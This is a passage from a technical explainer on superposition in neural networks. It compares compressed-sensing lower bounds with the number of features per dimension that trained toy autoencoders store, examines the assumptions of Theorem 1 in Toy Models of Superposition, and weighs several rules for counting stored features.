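When each feature is read along its own storage direction, as in the toy autoencoder, a simpler proof can use the fact that too many directions in a small space can't all be nearly perpendicular. This proof fails when features are read with separate probes. Garg and colleagues give a counterexample that starts from nearly perpendicular directions c_i and two further vectors a and b, nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the c_i. It stores feature i along v_i = c_i + 3a and reads it with the probe w_i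 = c_i + 3b. Any two storage directions then point almost the same way, with a cosine of about 0.9, while each probe is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's storage direction. Reading still works because a and b are nearly perpendicular, so v_i·w_j is close to c_i·c_j. This arrangement requires a larger constant in the number of dimensions. It is impossible if all vectors must have length close to 1, because each probe then has to point roughly along its feature's direction.

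### A bias and a ReLU don't change the order

Garg and colleagues prove that a ReLU does not weaken the k² bound, even though it doubled the number of features in the antipodal pair. They consider features with the values 0 and 1 and neurons that apply an increasing function to a weighted sum plus a bias. For every k-sparse input, the output must be positive exactly when the neuron's feature is active. Because the function is increasing, a larger output always comes from a larger weighted sum, so a threshold on the weighted sum alone would separate the active from the inactive cases equally well. A variant of the four-step proof shows that such thresholds need the same order of dimensions, (k²/log k) log(m/k), as long as k is below √m.

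A bias and a ReLU can therefore improve the constant but not the growth with k. This fits Ivanitskiy and colleagues' result that the toy decoder is guaranteed to identify the active features in every k-sparse input only when k is at most about √d.

### The effect on features per dimension

With all constants set to 1, the construction takes k² ln m dimensions. For 400 features with 4 active, that is about 96 dimensions, or 4 features per dimension. The classical formula k ln(m/k) gives 18 dimensions, or about 22 features per dimension. The formula for the lower bound gives 53 dimensions.

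These numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates. With its actual constant and a tolerated error of 1/2, the random construction would need 1,534 dimensions, although 400 are enough to give every feature its own. It needs fewer dimensions than there are features only above around 2,000 features. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues doesn't cover this case either, because for k = 4 and ε = 1/2 it requires more than 1,280 features. For 400 features, the proofs establish that the minimum number of dimensions is between 44 and 400.

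The two kinds of bound differ more in how they scale with layer size. With a fixed activation probability p, the classical bound allows the same number of features per dimension in layers of any size. Under the k² bound, that number falls as the layer grows, because k = pm grows too. For p = 0.01 and ε = 1/2, the averaging argument allows at most 7.2 features per dimension with 400 features, 3.5 with 1,000 and 1.25 with 10,000. With one matrix and a guarantee for every input, a large layer can therefore keep many features per dimension only if its features activate much more rarely than those of a small layer.

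### Most inputs instead of every input

The error reaches k/√d only when the errors from all k interfering features have the same sign. On a typical input, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and their sum is only about √(k/d). Keeping that below ε takes about k/ε² dimensions, times a logarithmic factor because all m estimates must be accurate at once.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a bound of this kind. The directions are random unit vectors and the decoder reads each feature along its own direction. Take any set of k features and give them values of size at most 1, chosen without regard to the directions. If h contains no noise, all m estimates are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ when

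d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

Noise is allowed too, if its scale shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln m) as the number of features grows.

Suppose a layer has 100,000 features with 50 active, and that ε is 1/2 and δ is 1 percent. Vompa's condition requires about 6,700 dimensions, or 15 features per dimension. According to the averaging argument, no linear decoder can be that accurate on every 50-sparse input with fewer than about 8,900 dimensions, even if probes are allowed to misjudge the strength of their own features. The two results don't conflict because they cover different inputs. In Vompa's theorem, the set of active features is fixed before the directions are drawn, and the draw may fail for that set. Averaged over all sets, this implies that some fixed W works for 99 percent of them, but the remaining 1 percent still contains an astronomical number of sets.

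The same formula shows where the second factor of k comes from. Covering every set at once by adding up failure probabilities requires δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of sets. Then ln(1/δ) is about k ln(m/k), and the formula multiplies this by k, so the total is again of order k² ln(m/k).

For 400 features with 4 active, the condition still requires 361 dimensions, nearly one per feature. This estimate is conservative because it uses Hoeffding's inequality. Vompa ran 40,000 random trials for each of many settings, with 512 to 4,096 features and 64 to 512 dimensions, and found that a normal approximation closely matches the failure rate when failures are rare. That approximation lowers the requirement to about 280 dimensions. So a toy layer with 30 dimensions can't transmit its features along nearly perpendicular random directions, at least not at this accuracy. With 4 features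 at full strength, typical interference would be √(4/30) = 0.37, and about one inactive feature in six would have a readout above 1/2 or below −1/2.

Borobia and colleagues measured the worst case for particular matrices. For features with values 0 and 1, they solved an optimisation problem for each feature to find how many features can be active before no weighted sum with a threshold can detect that feature on every input. In random matrices with twice as many features as dimensions, the value for the weakest feature rose from 3.2 at d = 50 to 8.9 at d = 400, growing roughly as d to the power 0.50, as k² ∝ d predicts. Their theoretical results instead allow k to grow as d/log d when the set of active features is chosen at random.

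They also trained small networks on a toy task with the same proportions. Training with a fourth-power loss increased the limit to 4.5 at d = 50 and 10.5 at d = 400, but the relative advantage over random matrices shrank with width. With squared error, the limit fell to about 1, meaning that at least one feature became undetectable as soon as a second one could be active.

Directions in real language models interfere about as much on average as random ones do, though they are not random. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices, 16 from inside a language model and 24 from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's hidden vectors into candidate features. With the best linear decoder for each matrix, the average squared interference was 0.6 to 20 percent above the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 0.05 percent for random matrices of the same shapes. The difference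 was larger in the worst case, where decoding was guaranteed to fail with 4 to 40 fewer active features than for the random matrices. These figures depend only on the matrices and don't reflect which features actually occur together.

### Finding the active features is easier than reading their values

The bounds also depend on what counts as success. Shi and colleagues review a result on average squared error for independent features of equal variance. Every linear decoder leaves at least m − d of the m units of variance unexplained, so R², averaged over the features, is at most d/m. This bound doesn't depend on sparsity. It is 1/2 for the antipodal pair. For 100,000 features in 6,700 dimensions it is only 0.067, even though, by Vompa's theorem, all the estimates are within 1/2 of the true values on 99 percent of sets.

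In this example, each feature is inactive on 1,999 of every 2,000 inputs, but its probe's output on those inputs still contains interference of about 0.09. The mean square of this interference is 0.0074, while the feature's variance is only 0.0005 if its values are 1 or −1 when active. The probe's squared error is about 15 times that of always predicting 0. A threshold at 1/2 removes nearly all of these errors, because interference that large is rare. Active features still pass the threshold, and if their size is known to be 1, their values can be recovered exactly.

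A nonlinearity can therefore greatly affect a network's average loss without changing the order of the worst-case bound. A ReLU with a negative bias acts like a threshold, except that it also shrinks the active features.

Borobia and colleagues emphasise the same difference. With more features than dimensions, linear estimates of the values can't all be exact, while a threshold can identify the active features without error. For a layer with d = 1,000 dimensions and m = d² = 1 million features, or a thousand features per dimension, Vompa's condition with the same ε and δ allows up to 6 active features. A threshold then finds them on at least 99 percent of sets of active features. If the six have random signs, the root-mean-square error of the linear estimates, averaged over the features, is at least about 0.08 for every choice of directions and probes that read their own feature at full strength.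 On average, though, each feature would be active on only six inputs in a million.

### Decoders between one layer and full optimisation

The table compares the results for different decoders. The last column sets the unknown constants to 1.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | What counts as success | Dimensions | m = 400, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any procedure, exact arithmetic | all k-sparse | exact values | 2k | 8 |
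| ℓ1 minimisation | all k-sparse | exact values, stable under noise | about k ln(m/k) | 18 |
| One matrix | all k-sparse, values from −1 to 1 | every value within ε | between (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) and k² ln m | 53 to 96 |
| One matrix, a bias and a ReLU | all k-sparse, values 0 or 1 | active features identified | same as for one matrix | 53 to 96 |
| One matrix, random directions | most k-sparse, values from −1 to 1 | every value within ε | about k ln m | 24 |

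Later layers of a network can correct the first reading. In the triangle, suppose a second layer has access to h and the first estimate x' = (1/2, 1/2, 0). It can compute the part of h that x' doesn't account for, h − Wx', multiply it by Wᵀ, add the result to x' and apply the ReLU again, which gives (3/4, 3/4, 0). Another round gives (7/8, 7/8, 0), and every further round halves the error. Iterative sparse-recovery algorithms work this way, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can carry them out. The k² bound from Garg and colleagues therefore limits what the next layer can read, but the network as a whole may recover more. They leave open how many dimensions a two-layer decoder needs.

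Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing with features takes far more neurons than storing them. Storing m features takes only about log m neurons when few of them are active at once. A fixed-depth network that can be set to compute any list of m logical combinations of features, such as "feature 3 and feature 8 are both active", needs at least about √(m log m) neurons, even if only two input features are active at a time.

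## The theorem that applies the bound to the toy autoencoder, and where its assumptions fail

Elhage and colleagues turn the compressed-sensing bound into an upper limit on superposition. If no procedure can recover k-sparse vectors of length m from fewer than about k log(m/k) dimensions, then a matrix followed by a ReLU can't either, so d dimensions hold only a limited number of features. Setting k = pm, where p is the fraction of features that are active, they conclude that this number grows only in proportion to d when p is fixed, which they call good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition. The limit still rises steeply as p falls, and they hope that this is an artefact of the proofs. For strong decoders it isn't, because ℓ1 minimisation can recover nearly as many features as the limit allows.

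They also call the connection "not entirely straightforward" and list four ways in which their network differs from compressed sensing:

- Compressed sensing solves an optimisation problem for each input, while the network has a single layer.
- Compressed sensing counts the nonzero entries, while the toy data fix the probability that an entry is nonzero. The number of active features is then bounded only with high probability.
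- Compressed sensing requires a measurement matrix with a special structure, such as the restricted isometry property. The network learns its matrix and often ignores many features to make the others easier to recover.
- The toy features differ in importance, so the network may recover some accurately and others not at all.

The weaker decoder only makes the limit harder to exceed. The other differences matter more, because the limit applies only to networks that recover their inputs in the sense the proof requires.

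### Theorem 1 and Lemma 1

The last appendix of *Toy Models of Superposition* considers autoencoders of the form

T(x) = ReLU(W₂W₁x − b),

where W₁ is a d × m matrix and W₂ is an m × d matrix that need not be its transpose. Theorem 1 assumes that T recovers all x with |T(x) − x| ≤ ε, for a sufficiently small ε, and that W₁ has the restricted isometry property of order k. It concludes that d is at least of order k log(m/k).

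The proof depends on Lemma 1, which constructs a compressed-sensing algorithm from the autoencoder. Given the hidden vector h, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Run the network's own decoder to get the estimate ReLU(W₂h − b).
2. Keep the k largest entries of the estimate and set the others to zero.
3. Among the vectors that are nonzero only in those k positions and that W₁ maps to h, find the one closest to the result of step 2.

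In the colour triangle with red = green = 1 and blue = 0, the toy decoder returns (1/2, 1/2, 0). With k = 2, step 2 keeps red and green, and only one combination of their arrows gives h, so step 3 returns the correct answer, (1, 1, 0). The network only has to find which features are active, because step 3 computes their values. The restricted isometry property ensures that any k columns of W₁ are linearly independent, so step 3 never has more than one solution.

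Elhage and colleagues then apply the lower bound of Do Ba and colleagues to this algorithm, which gives Theorem 1.

### Which inputs, and how small an error

For the theorem to be of interest, "all x" in its assumption has to mean all k-sparse x. Taken literally, it would include x with negative entries, which a ReLU can't output. But even recovering every x with entries between 0 and 1 is impossible with fewer dimensions than features. If d is less than m, W₁ maps some nonzero vector v to zero. We can scale v so that its largest entry is 1 in absolute value, and write it as v⁺ − v⁻, where v⁺ keeps the positive entries of v and v⁻ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Both v⁺ and v⁻ are allowed inputs and have the same hidden vector, so T returns the same answer for both. They are at least 1 apart, so T is off by at least 1/2 on one of them. For any ε below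 1/2, the literal assumption therefore forces d = m, and the theorem would apply only to networks that don't compress.

The proof's condition on ε then fails. Step 2 must pick out the right positions, and the appendix tries to guarantee this by requiring ε to be smaller than "the (k + 1)th largest entry in x". A k-sparse vector has at most k nonzero entries, so its (k + 1)th largest entry is zero and no positive ε qualifies. The current web version has the same wording. The condition doesn't guarantee the right positions for other vectors either. For k = 1 and x = (0.80, 0.79), it allows an error of 0.1, but the output (0.75, 0.85) is within 0.1 of x and has its largest entry in the wrong position.

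Step 2 is safe if every active feature is larger than √2·ε. An inactive feature's output can overtake an active feature's only if the two errors add up to at least the active feature's value, and two errors whose combined length is at most ε add up to at most √2·ε. In the triangle, red = 1 and green = 0.2 violate this condition. The toy decoder returns 0.9 for red and 0 for both green and blue, so step 2 has no basis for choosing between green and blue.

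The toy data also violate this assumption for every fixed ε, because their features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and can be arbitrarily small. With ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.07, and a quarter of inputs with four active features have at least one below it. With 50 active features, 97 percent do. The theorem could still hold if it covered only inputs whose active features exceed some minimum, as they do when every feature is either 0 or 1.

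Training minimises the average error, not the error on every input, and Vompa regards guarantees for individual inputs, rather than uniform ones, as the regime in which networks typically operate. The difference grows with the size of the layer because ε bounds the length of the whole error vector. For example, with 2,000 features in 1,000 antipodal pairs, p = 0.05 and zero bias, an average of 100 features are active. The decoder accounts for 97 percent of the variance of each feature, so by the usual standard the network stores all of them well. But on 92 percent of inputs, at least one pair has both of its features active, so the network can't recover the input in full. The root-mean-square length of the error is 0.91.

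Elhage and colleagues note a related mismatch between the abrupt changes in their networks and those in compressed sensing. The compressed-sensing results describe recovery of the entire vector, while their own describe a single feature, and they say the connection isn't obvious.

### Trained directions lack the restricted isometry property

An antipodal pair maps (1, 1) to zero, so δ₂ is at least 1, while the restricted isometry property requires it to be well below 1. A single such pair in the network violates the assumption for every k ≥ 2. In the triangle, δ₂ is 1/2, but (1, 1, 1) maps to zero, so the property fails at order 3.

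The networks still work because they rarely receive the inputs that collide. Shi and colleagues warn that anyone who applies a sparse-recovery guarantee to a trained network has to check that the network has the property the guarantee requires.

The restricted isometry property also rules out collisions that cannot happen in the toy data. *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009) uses 2k directions spread as evenly as possible in 2k − 1 dimensions to show that a δ_k above 1/2 can't guarantee recovery. For k = 2, these are the four directions from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. They add up to zero, so (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, −1) have the same hidden vector. Both are 2-sparse, so no decoder can recover every 2-sparse vector. But toy features are never negative, so the second vector never occurs.

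### The lower bound doesn't need the property

The appendix restates the result of Do Ba and colleagues for a matrix "with the restricted isometry property", but the original Theorem 3.1 and Corollary 3.1 do not assume this property. They apply to any matrix and any decoder, as long as the decoder meets the stated guarantee for every x. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* gives the result in the same general form.

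That guarantee also covers vectors that are only approximately sparse, which the packing proof depends on. The algorithm in Lemma 1 doesn't handle such vectors. If x has k large entries and many small ones, the small ones also contribute to h. The k columns selected in step 2 span only k of the d dimensions, and h generally lies outside that span, leaving step 3 without a solution. According to the appendix, step 3 returns the nearest k-sparse vector to x, but this holds only if x is itself k-sparse.

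For k-sparse x, Lemma 1 provides exact recovery, given the right positions. But exact recovery needs only about 2k dimensions, as *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) also notes, so Lemma 1 alone does not imply the logarithm in the bound.

The conclusion of Theorem 1 is nevertheless true for k ≥ 2, because it follows from the restricted isometry property alone. *Sparsity Lower Bounds for Dimensionality Reducing Maps* (2012) states that every matrix with this property has at least on the order of k log(m/k) rows. This can be proved with a packing argument. There is a set of at least (m/2k)^(k/4) binary vectors with k/2 ones each, any two of which differ in at least k/2 places. Their differences are k-sparse, so W₁ keeps the vectors apart, and it also keeps each of them within a fixed distance of the origin. If δ_k = 0.2, at most 3.45^d such points fit into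 d dimensions, so d must be at least about 0.2·k ln(m/2k).

This argument doesn't involve the autoencoder. A matrix with the property needs that many rows even if no one decodes anything. A smaller δ_k requires even more rows. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that, with many more features than dimensions, d must be at least a constant times k/δ_k², so halving δ_k can quadruple the dimensions required.

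For k = 1, the property only fixes the lengths of the directions, and Theorem 1 is false. A counterexample places m features at equal angles θ_i around a circle and stores feature i in three dimensions along (cos θ_i, sin θ_i, 1)/√2. The probe for feature i is √2·(g cos θ_i, g sin θ_i, 1 − g), where g = 1/(1 − cos(2π/m)), and the bias is zero. Each probe gives exactly 1 for its own feature and zero or less for every other feature, so the ReLU exactly recovers every input with a single active feature, whatever its strength. Three dimensions are therefore enough for any m. With 10,000 features, k ln(m/k) is 9.2, and the network stores more than 3,000 features per dimension. However, g is then about five million, and two active features can badly distort each other's readings. The construction also requires that features are never negative.

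### Features with a zero direction

Theorem 1 assumes that all m features are stored. Trained networks often drop some, and Guo and colleagues find that this can happen at the loss minimum even when all features are equally important. If feature i's direction is the zero vector, an input with only that feature active gives the same h as an all-zero input, so the network's error is at least 1/2 on one of the two. The restricted isometry property also fails, even at order 1.

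Unlike the others, this problem is easy to fix. Dropped features add nothing to h, so we can delete them and apply the bound to the r features that remain. If all features have the same activation probability p, about pr of the remaining ones are active at once, and the limit on r/d is the same as the earlier limit on m/d. The bound then limits the number of features the network stores, which is what the experiments count. Features with short but nonzero directions are hard to classify as dropped or stored.

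### What the cap means for two features per dimension

Work on one-layer decoders gives a valid limit for the toy architecture. Suppose that T recovers every k-sparse input of zeros and ones to within some ε below 1/2. Then each output is above 1/2 when its feature is active and below 1/2 otherwise, so a threshold on a weighted sum of h identifies the active features. Garg and colleagues prove that, when m is large and k lies between 2 and a constant times log m, identifying them this way requires at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. Their result does not assume the restricted isometry property, and for large k it is much stronger than the k log(m/k) of Theorem 1. Elhage and colleagues had asked for tighter bounds.

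For k ≥ 2, a network made of antipodal pairs satisfies neither set of assumptions, because its error on some inputs with two active features is too large for any small ε. The limits for uniform recovery therefore don't apply to it. For k = 1, the network recovers every input exactly, but the limits then allow far more than two features per dimension.

Comparing the network's count with the formula is not a test either, because a count of two features per dimension is under the limit at every activation probability, whether the network recovers its inputs well or badly. With C = 1, the limit 1/(p ln(1/p)) has a minimum of about 2.7 features per dimension, at p = 0.37. With the explicit constant of Do Ba and colleagues, the minimum is about 9.7.

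## Training experiments with identical features: how many are stored per dimension

Trained networks form antipodal pairs over a wide range of activation probabilities. Elhage and colleagues found this by training the toy autoencoder with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. They gave all features the same importance and the same activation probability p, a setting they call uniform superposition, and repeated the training for many values of p. The importance can be set to 1, because scaling all importances by the same number scales the loss without moving its minimum.

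Elhage and colleagues measured how many features each network had learned by summing the squared lengths |w_i|², and plotted d divided by this sum, the number of dimensions per feature. This value is 1 for a network that gives each of 30 features its own dimension. It falls unevenly as the features become rarer. They call the curve "sticky" at 1 and at 1/2, where it stays nearly flat while the features keep getting rarer. In the networks at 1/2, they found features stored in antipodal pairs, one pair per dimension, so 30 dimensions hold 60 features and the network drops the other 340.

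They also report that the total number of features hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions, and that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features learned. At a fixed p, the trained network therefore stores about the same number of features per dimension, however many dimensions it has. For pairs, this is because 30 more dimensions make room for 30 more pairs.

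### How much of a dimension each feature gets

The sum of squared lengths describes a network as a whole. To see what happens to individual features, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up how strongly all features, including feature i itself, project onto its direction.

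In an antipodal pair, the directions are 1 and −1, so each feature has D_i = 1/(1² + (−1)²) = 1/2. In a triangle, each direction has an overlap of −1/2 with the other two, so D_i is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a regular pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The squared overlaps, including the feature's overlap with itself, add up to 2.5, so D_i is 2/5. In general, if N directions of equal length are spread evenly over r dimensions, each feature gets r/N of a dimension.

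Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature at every sparsity and found that the points cluster at a few fractions, each corresponding to a geometric shape. Features the network hasn't learned have a D_i of 0. The last column of the table shows how many features a 30-dimensional layer would hold if they were all arranged in copies of one shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D_i | Features per dimension | Features in 30 dimensions |
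|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 | 40 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 60 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 | 75 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 | 80 |

A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one turned 45 degrees relative to the other. Even a layer made up only of square antiprisms would drop 320 of the 400 features.

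Elhage and colleagues suggest that shapes of one, two and three dimensions appear in a 30-dimensional layer because many good arrangements in high dimensions combine small shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Features in different subspaces don't interfere, which protects the network against many small errors adding up. The plotted fractions support this. Five points spread over a sphere form a triangular bipyramid, which is a triangle with one point above it and one below. If the five features shared their three dimensions equally, each would get 3/5. The plot instead has points at 2/3 and 1/2, the values for a triangle and a separate pair.

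The shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. If one feature is active at a time and all stored features have length 1, minimising the toy loss also spreads points on a sphere, though with a different repulsion. This explains why the antiprism appears and the cube does not. Eight features at the corners of a cube also get 3/8 of a dimension each, so D_i is the same for both shapes. But the ReLU removes only negative interference, so positive overlaps still add to the loss. For each feature, the squares of these overlaps sum to 0.33 in the cube and 0.26 in the antiprism.

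### Why pairs persist over a wide range

For features that are 0 or 1, storing an antipodal pair in one dimension gives a lower error than storing a single feature when p, the probability that a feature is active, is below 1/3. The toy features vary between 0 and 1, which reduces the error when both features of a pair are active. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so the pair's total error is p²/3. Storing one feature and always outputting the average for the other gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. The pair therefore has a lower error whenever p is below 4/7, even if features are active about half the time.

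At the sparse end, antipodal pairs are hard to beat because no denser arrangement avoids positive interference. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can be chosen so that no two have a positive overlap. This can be proved by picking one direction, v, and removing from each of the others its component along v. The overlap of two directions u and w then changes from u·w to u·w − (u·v)(w·v)/|v|², which is no larger because neither u nor w overlaps positively with v. The shortened vectors lie in d − 1 dimensions and still have no positive overlaps. At most one of them is zero, because only a direction exactly opposite v shrinks to zero, and two such directions would overlap positively with each other. Each step therefore removes one dimension and at most two directions, so repeating it gives the limit of 2d. A layer of antipodal pairs reaches this limit.

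When a network stores more than two features per dimension, even one active feature partly activates others. In the pentagon, each active feature adds 0.31 of its value to both neighbours. Elhage and colleagues observed that the trained network counters this with a slightly negative bias, and that feature directions longer than 1 make up for what the bias subtracts from the active feature.

When features are so rare that two are almost never active together, the best reconstruction for each shape can be calculated. For a regular pentagon, the loss is smallest when |w_i|² is about 1.37 and the bias is about −0.28, and the outputs then account for about 95 percent of each feature's variance. The best value for the square antiprism is about 94 percent, while pairs, triangles and tetrahedra reach 100 percent in this limit. Multiplying by the number of features per dimension gives 2 features'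 worth of variance per dimension for pairs, 2.4 for pentagons and 2.5 for antiprisms. When features are rare enough, pentagons and antiprisms therefore capture more variance than pairs, even though they reconstruct each feature imperfectly. When features are more common, simultaneous activity adds more error to the pentagon than to pairs, because each feature shares its plane with four others instead of sharing a line with one. In a separate experiment with five identical features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon at p = 0.05.

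### What the counting rules measure

The squared-length count is too high for the pentagon because its feature vectors are longer than 1. Five features with |w_i|² = 1.37 in two dimensions give a count of 3.4 features per dimension, but the actual number is 2.5. The count is exact when every feature is either absent or stored with length 1, and Elhage and colleagues offer it only as a rough count.

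The main advantage of adding up squared lengths shows when all features are active on every input. Training then favors no feature over another, and Elhage and colleagues note that the network represents arbitrary directions instead of individual features. Suppose it keeps a random 30-dimensional subspace of the 400-dimensional input space. Each feature's direction then has length about 0.27, and the squared lengths add up to 30, or one feature per dimension. This count is sensible because the layer transmits 30 numbers, but other rules give quite different counts.

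The table lists the number of features per dimension that several rules give for this network, a layer of 30 antipodal pairs, and a layer of 15 pentagons with the best length and bias. Features are very rare in both the antipodal and pentagon layers.

| Counting rule | Random subspace, p = 1 | Antipodal pairs | Pentagons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared lengths | 1 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Length of at least 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
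| Length of at least 0.01 | 13.3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Participation ratio | 12.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average of 1/D_i | 14.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| R² of at least 0.9, toy decoder | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| R² of at least 0.99, toy decoder | 0 | 2 | 0 |

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) counts a feature as represented if its direction has a length of at least 0.01. Before interference and bias, the toy network returns |w_i|² times the feature's value, so it returns a feature just above this threshold at one ten-thousandth of its strength. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a threshold of 1/2, at which the network returns a quarter of the value. In its trained toy networks with 1,000 features, the lengths were close to either 0 or 1, so any threshold in between gives the same count. Guo and colleagues found the same two groups in narrow networks even though all the features were identical.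 A threshold can give a misleading count when the lengths are spread out or all intermediate, as in the random subspace.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the feature dimensionalities D_i add up to about d when the network packs its features efficiently. Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley explains this in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, using leverage scores from numerical linear algebra. Feature i's leverage score is the largest share of the sum Σ_j (w_j·x)² that it can contribute for any vector x. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of W, which is at most d. Choosing x = ŵ_i makes the share exactly D_i, so D_i can't exceed the leverage score and the D_i add up to at most d. If the directions are spread evenly, D_i equals the leverage score and the sum is d. Shi and colleagues credit the inequality to Scherlis and colleagues (2022), who studied D_i as "capacity".

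The total therefore measures how fully the features use the available dimensions and does not limit their number. It is 30 for 30 pairs, for 10 antiprisms and for the random subspace with 400 features. Counting features requires the reciprocals 1/D_i, which measure how many features share a dimension, whether or not they can be separated. In the random subspace, the reciprocals average 14.2, more than the 400/30 = 13.3 features supplied per dimension, because features with short directions have large reciprocals. Three features stored in one dimension along 1, 1 and −1 each have D_i = 1/3, which counts as three features per dimension, although the hidden number depends on the first two only through their sum. Similarly, Tom McGrath's solution, in which two features both have the weight 1/√2, has the same D_i as the antipodal pair. Shi and colleagues stress that the statistic describes only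 the encoder and implies nothing about reconstruction accuracy.

Shi and colleagues propose a measure that includes accuracy, called the packing degree. For a given type of decoder and a tolerance ε, it is the size of the largest set of features that a single decoder can read with R² of at least 1 − ε, divided by d. Every feature in the set must also overlap with another one. A layer that stores features in perpendicular directions therefore scores 0, even though it stores one feature per dimension perfectly.

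The result depends on ε, sometimes abruptly. For toy features between 0 and 1, the antipodal pair has R² = 1 − 2p/(4 − 3p) with the toy decoder and no bias. If we require an R² of at least 0.95, the pair counts as two features up to p = 0.093, but if we require 0.99, it does so only up to about 0.02. Above those values of p, the count with this decoder drops from two to zero, although the weights haven't changed. The pentagon never passes at 0.99, since the toy decoder accounts for at most 95 percent of the variance. This is still the most suitable rule in the table for comparison with a recovery theorem, because it specifies a decoder and a permitted error. It requires knowing the true features and how often they occur, which is possible in toy networks.

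### An entropy count for networks with unknown features

In a real network, nobody knows the true features, so none of these rules applies directly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that needs only estimates of them. They train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden vectors and record how strongly each of its candidate features activates over many inputs. With q_i for candidate i's share of all this activity, the effective number of features is

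F = e^H, where H = −Σ_i q_i ln q_i.

Dividing F by the number of neurons gives effective features per dimension. If 60 features have equal shares, F is 60, so a 30-neuron layer that stores them as antipodal pairs scores 2, the same as under most other counting rules. Unequal shares lower F, so three features with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 count as about 2.8.

F can be understood as an effective number of features that gives less weight to those with little activity. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, for example, 21,000 candidate features were active at some point, but F was 5,600. Bereska and colleagues describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry a layer's features without interference. This can't be literally true in a linear code, because three independent features need three perpendicular directions however unequally the network uses them.

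Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and 5 neurons, trained at sparsities from nearly dense to nearly empty. Each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before it. When computed directly from the toy networks' weights, the entropy count and the squared-length count both had a correlation of 0.99 with the reference values. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the toy networks' hidden vectors, without using the true features. The entropy count still had a correlation of 0.94, but the squared-length count, computed from the sparse autoencoders' weights, gave values from 0.1 to 0.7 when the correct values were 1 to 4. One reason for this error is that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the squared-length count.

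This validation is weaker than the correlations suggest. The reference values came from the toy networks' weights, so the test measures agreement with another geometric count, not whether a decoder could recover the features. The two counts could also correlate highly yet differ by a constant factor. Bereska and colleagues warn that absolute counts depend on the size of the sparse autoencoder and recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. In a test on a network trained on parity puzzles, the count levelled off as the autoencoder grew, provided that the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into several. An absolute figure, such as 20 effective features per neuron, therefore can't reliably be compared with k log(m/k).

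### The measured counts beside the bound

For a fixed activation probability p, the number of features grows in proportion to d in both the classical bound and the uniform experiment, but the factor differs. In the bound, the factor is 1/(C p ln(1/p)), which rises smoothly and without limit as features become rarer. With C = 1, it is 4.3 features per dimension at p = 0.1, 6.7 at p = 0.05 and 145 at p = 0.001. In the experiment, the factor stays at 2 over a wide range of p, then rises as the features form a few denser shapes.

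The densest of the named shapes has 2.67 features per dimension. The C = 1 formula gives at least 2.72 at every sparsity, so none of these shapes can exceed it.

The design also limits the count to 13.3 features per dimension, because the network receives only 400 features and has 30 dimensions. The C = 1 value passes 13.3 at p ≈ 0.019, so the experiment can't reach it for rarer features. To match the C = 1 value, a 30-dimensional layer would have to store about 650 features at p = 0.01 and about 4,300 at p = 0.001. The input would need many more features than that to show whether the network stops there on its own. At p = 0.001, an input of 400 features also has nothing active two times out of three.

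The pentagon at p = 0.05 has the same problem on a smaller scale. It stores 2.5 features per dimension, compared with the bound's 6.7, but the network had only two dimensions and was given only five features. It stored all five, so the experimenter's choice of five features determined the count.

Guo and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using 10,000 identical features, 50 active on average, and varying the layer's width. They counted stored features with the participation ratio and found more than one per dimension at every width. The number per dimension peaked near the width at which the network begins to store all 10,000 features. Beyond that width it can only fall, because adding dimensions no longer adds features. Over part of the range below the peak, doubling the dimensions more than doubled the features, so the proportionality that Elhage and colleagues report is only approximate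 here.

The width needed to store every feature grows as pm ln(1/p), with a constant of order one that depends on how much the feature values vary. Guo and colleagues point out that this has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound. The scaling implies that networks store far more than two features per dimension when the features are rare enough. The plateau at two therefore holds only over a range of p and isn't a general limit of the toy architecture.

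#### A direct test of the C = 1 value

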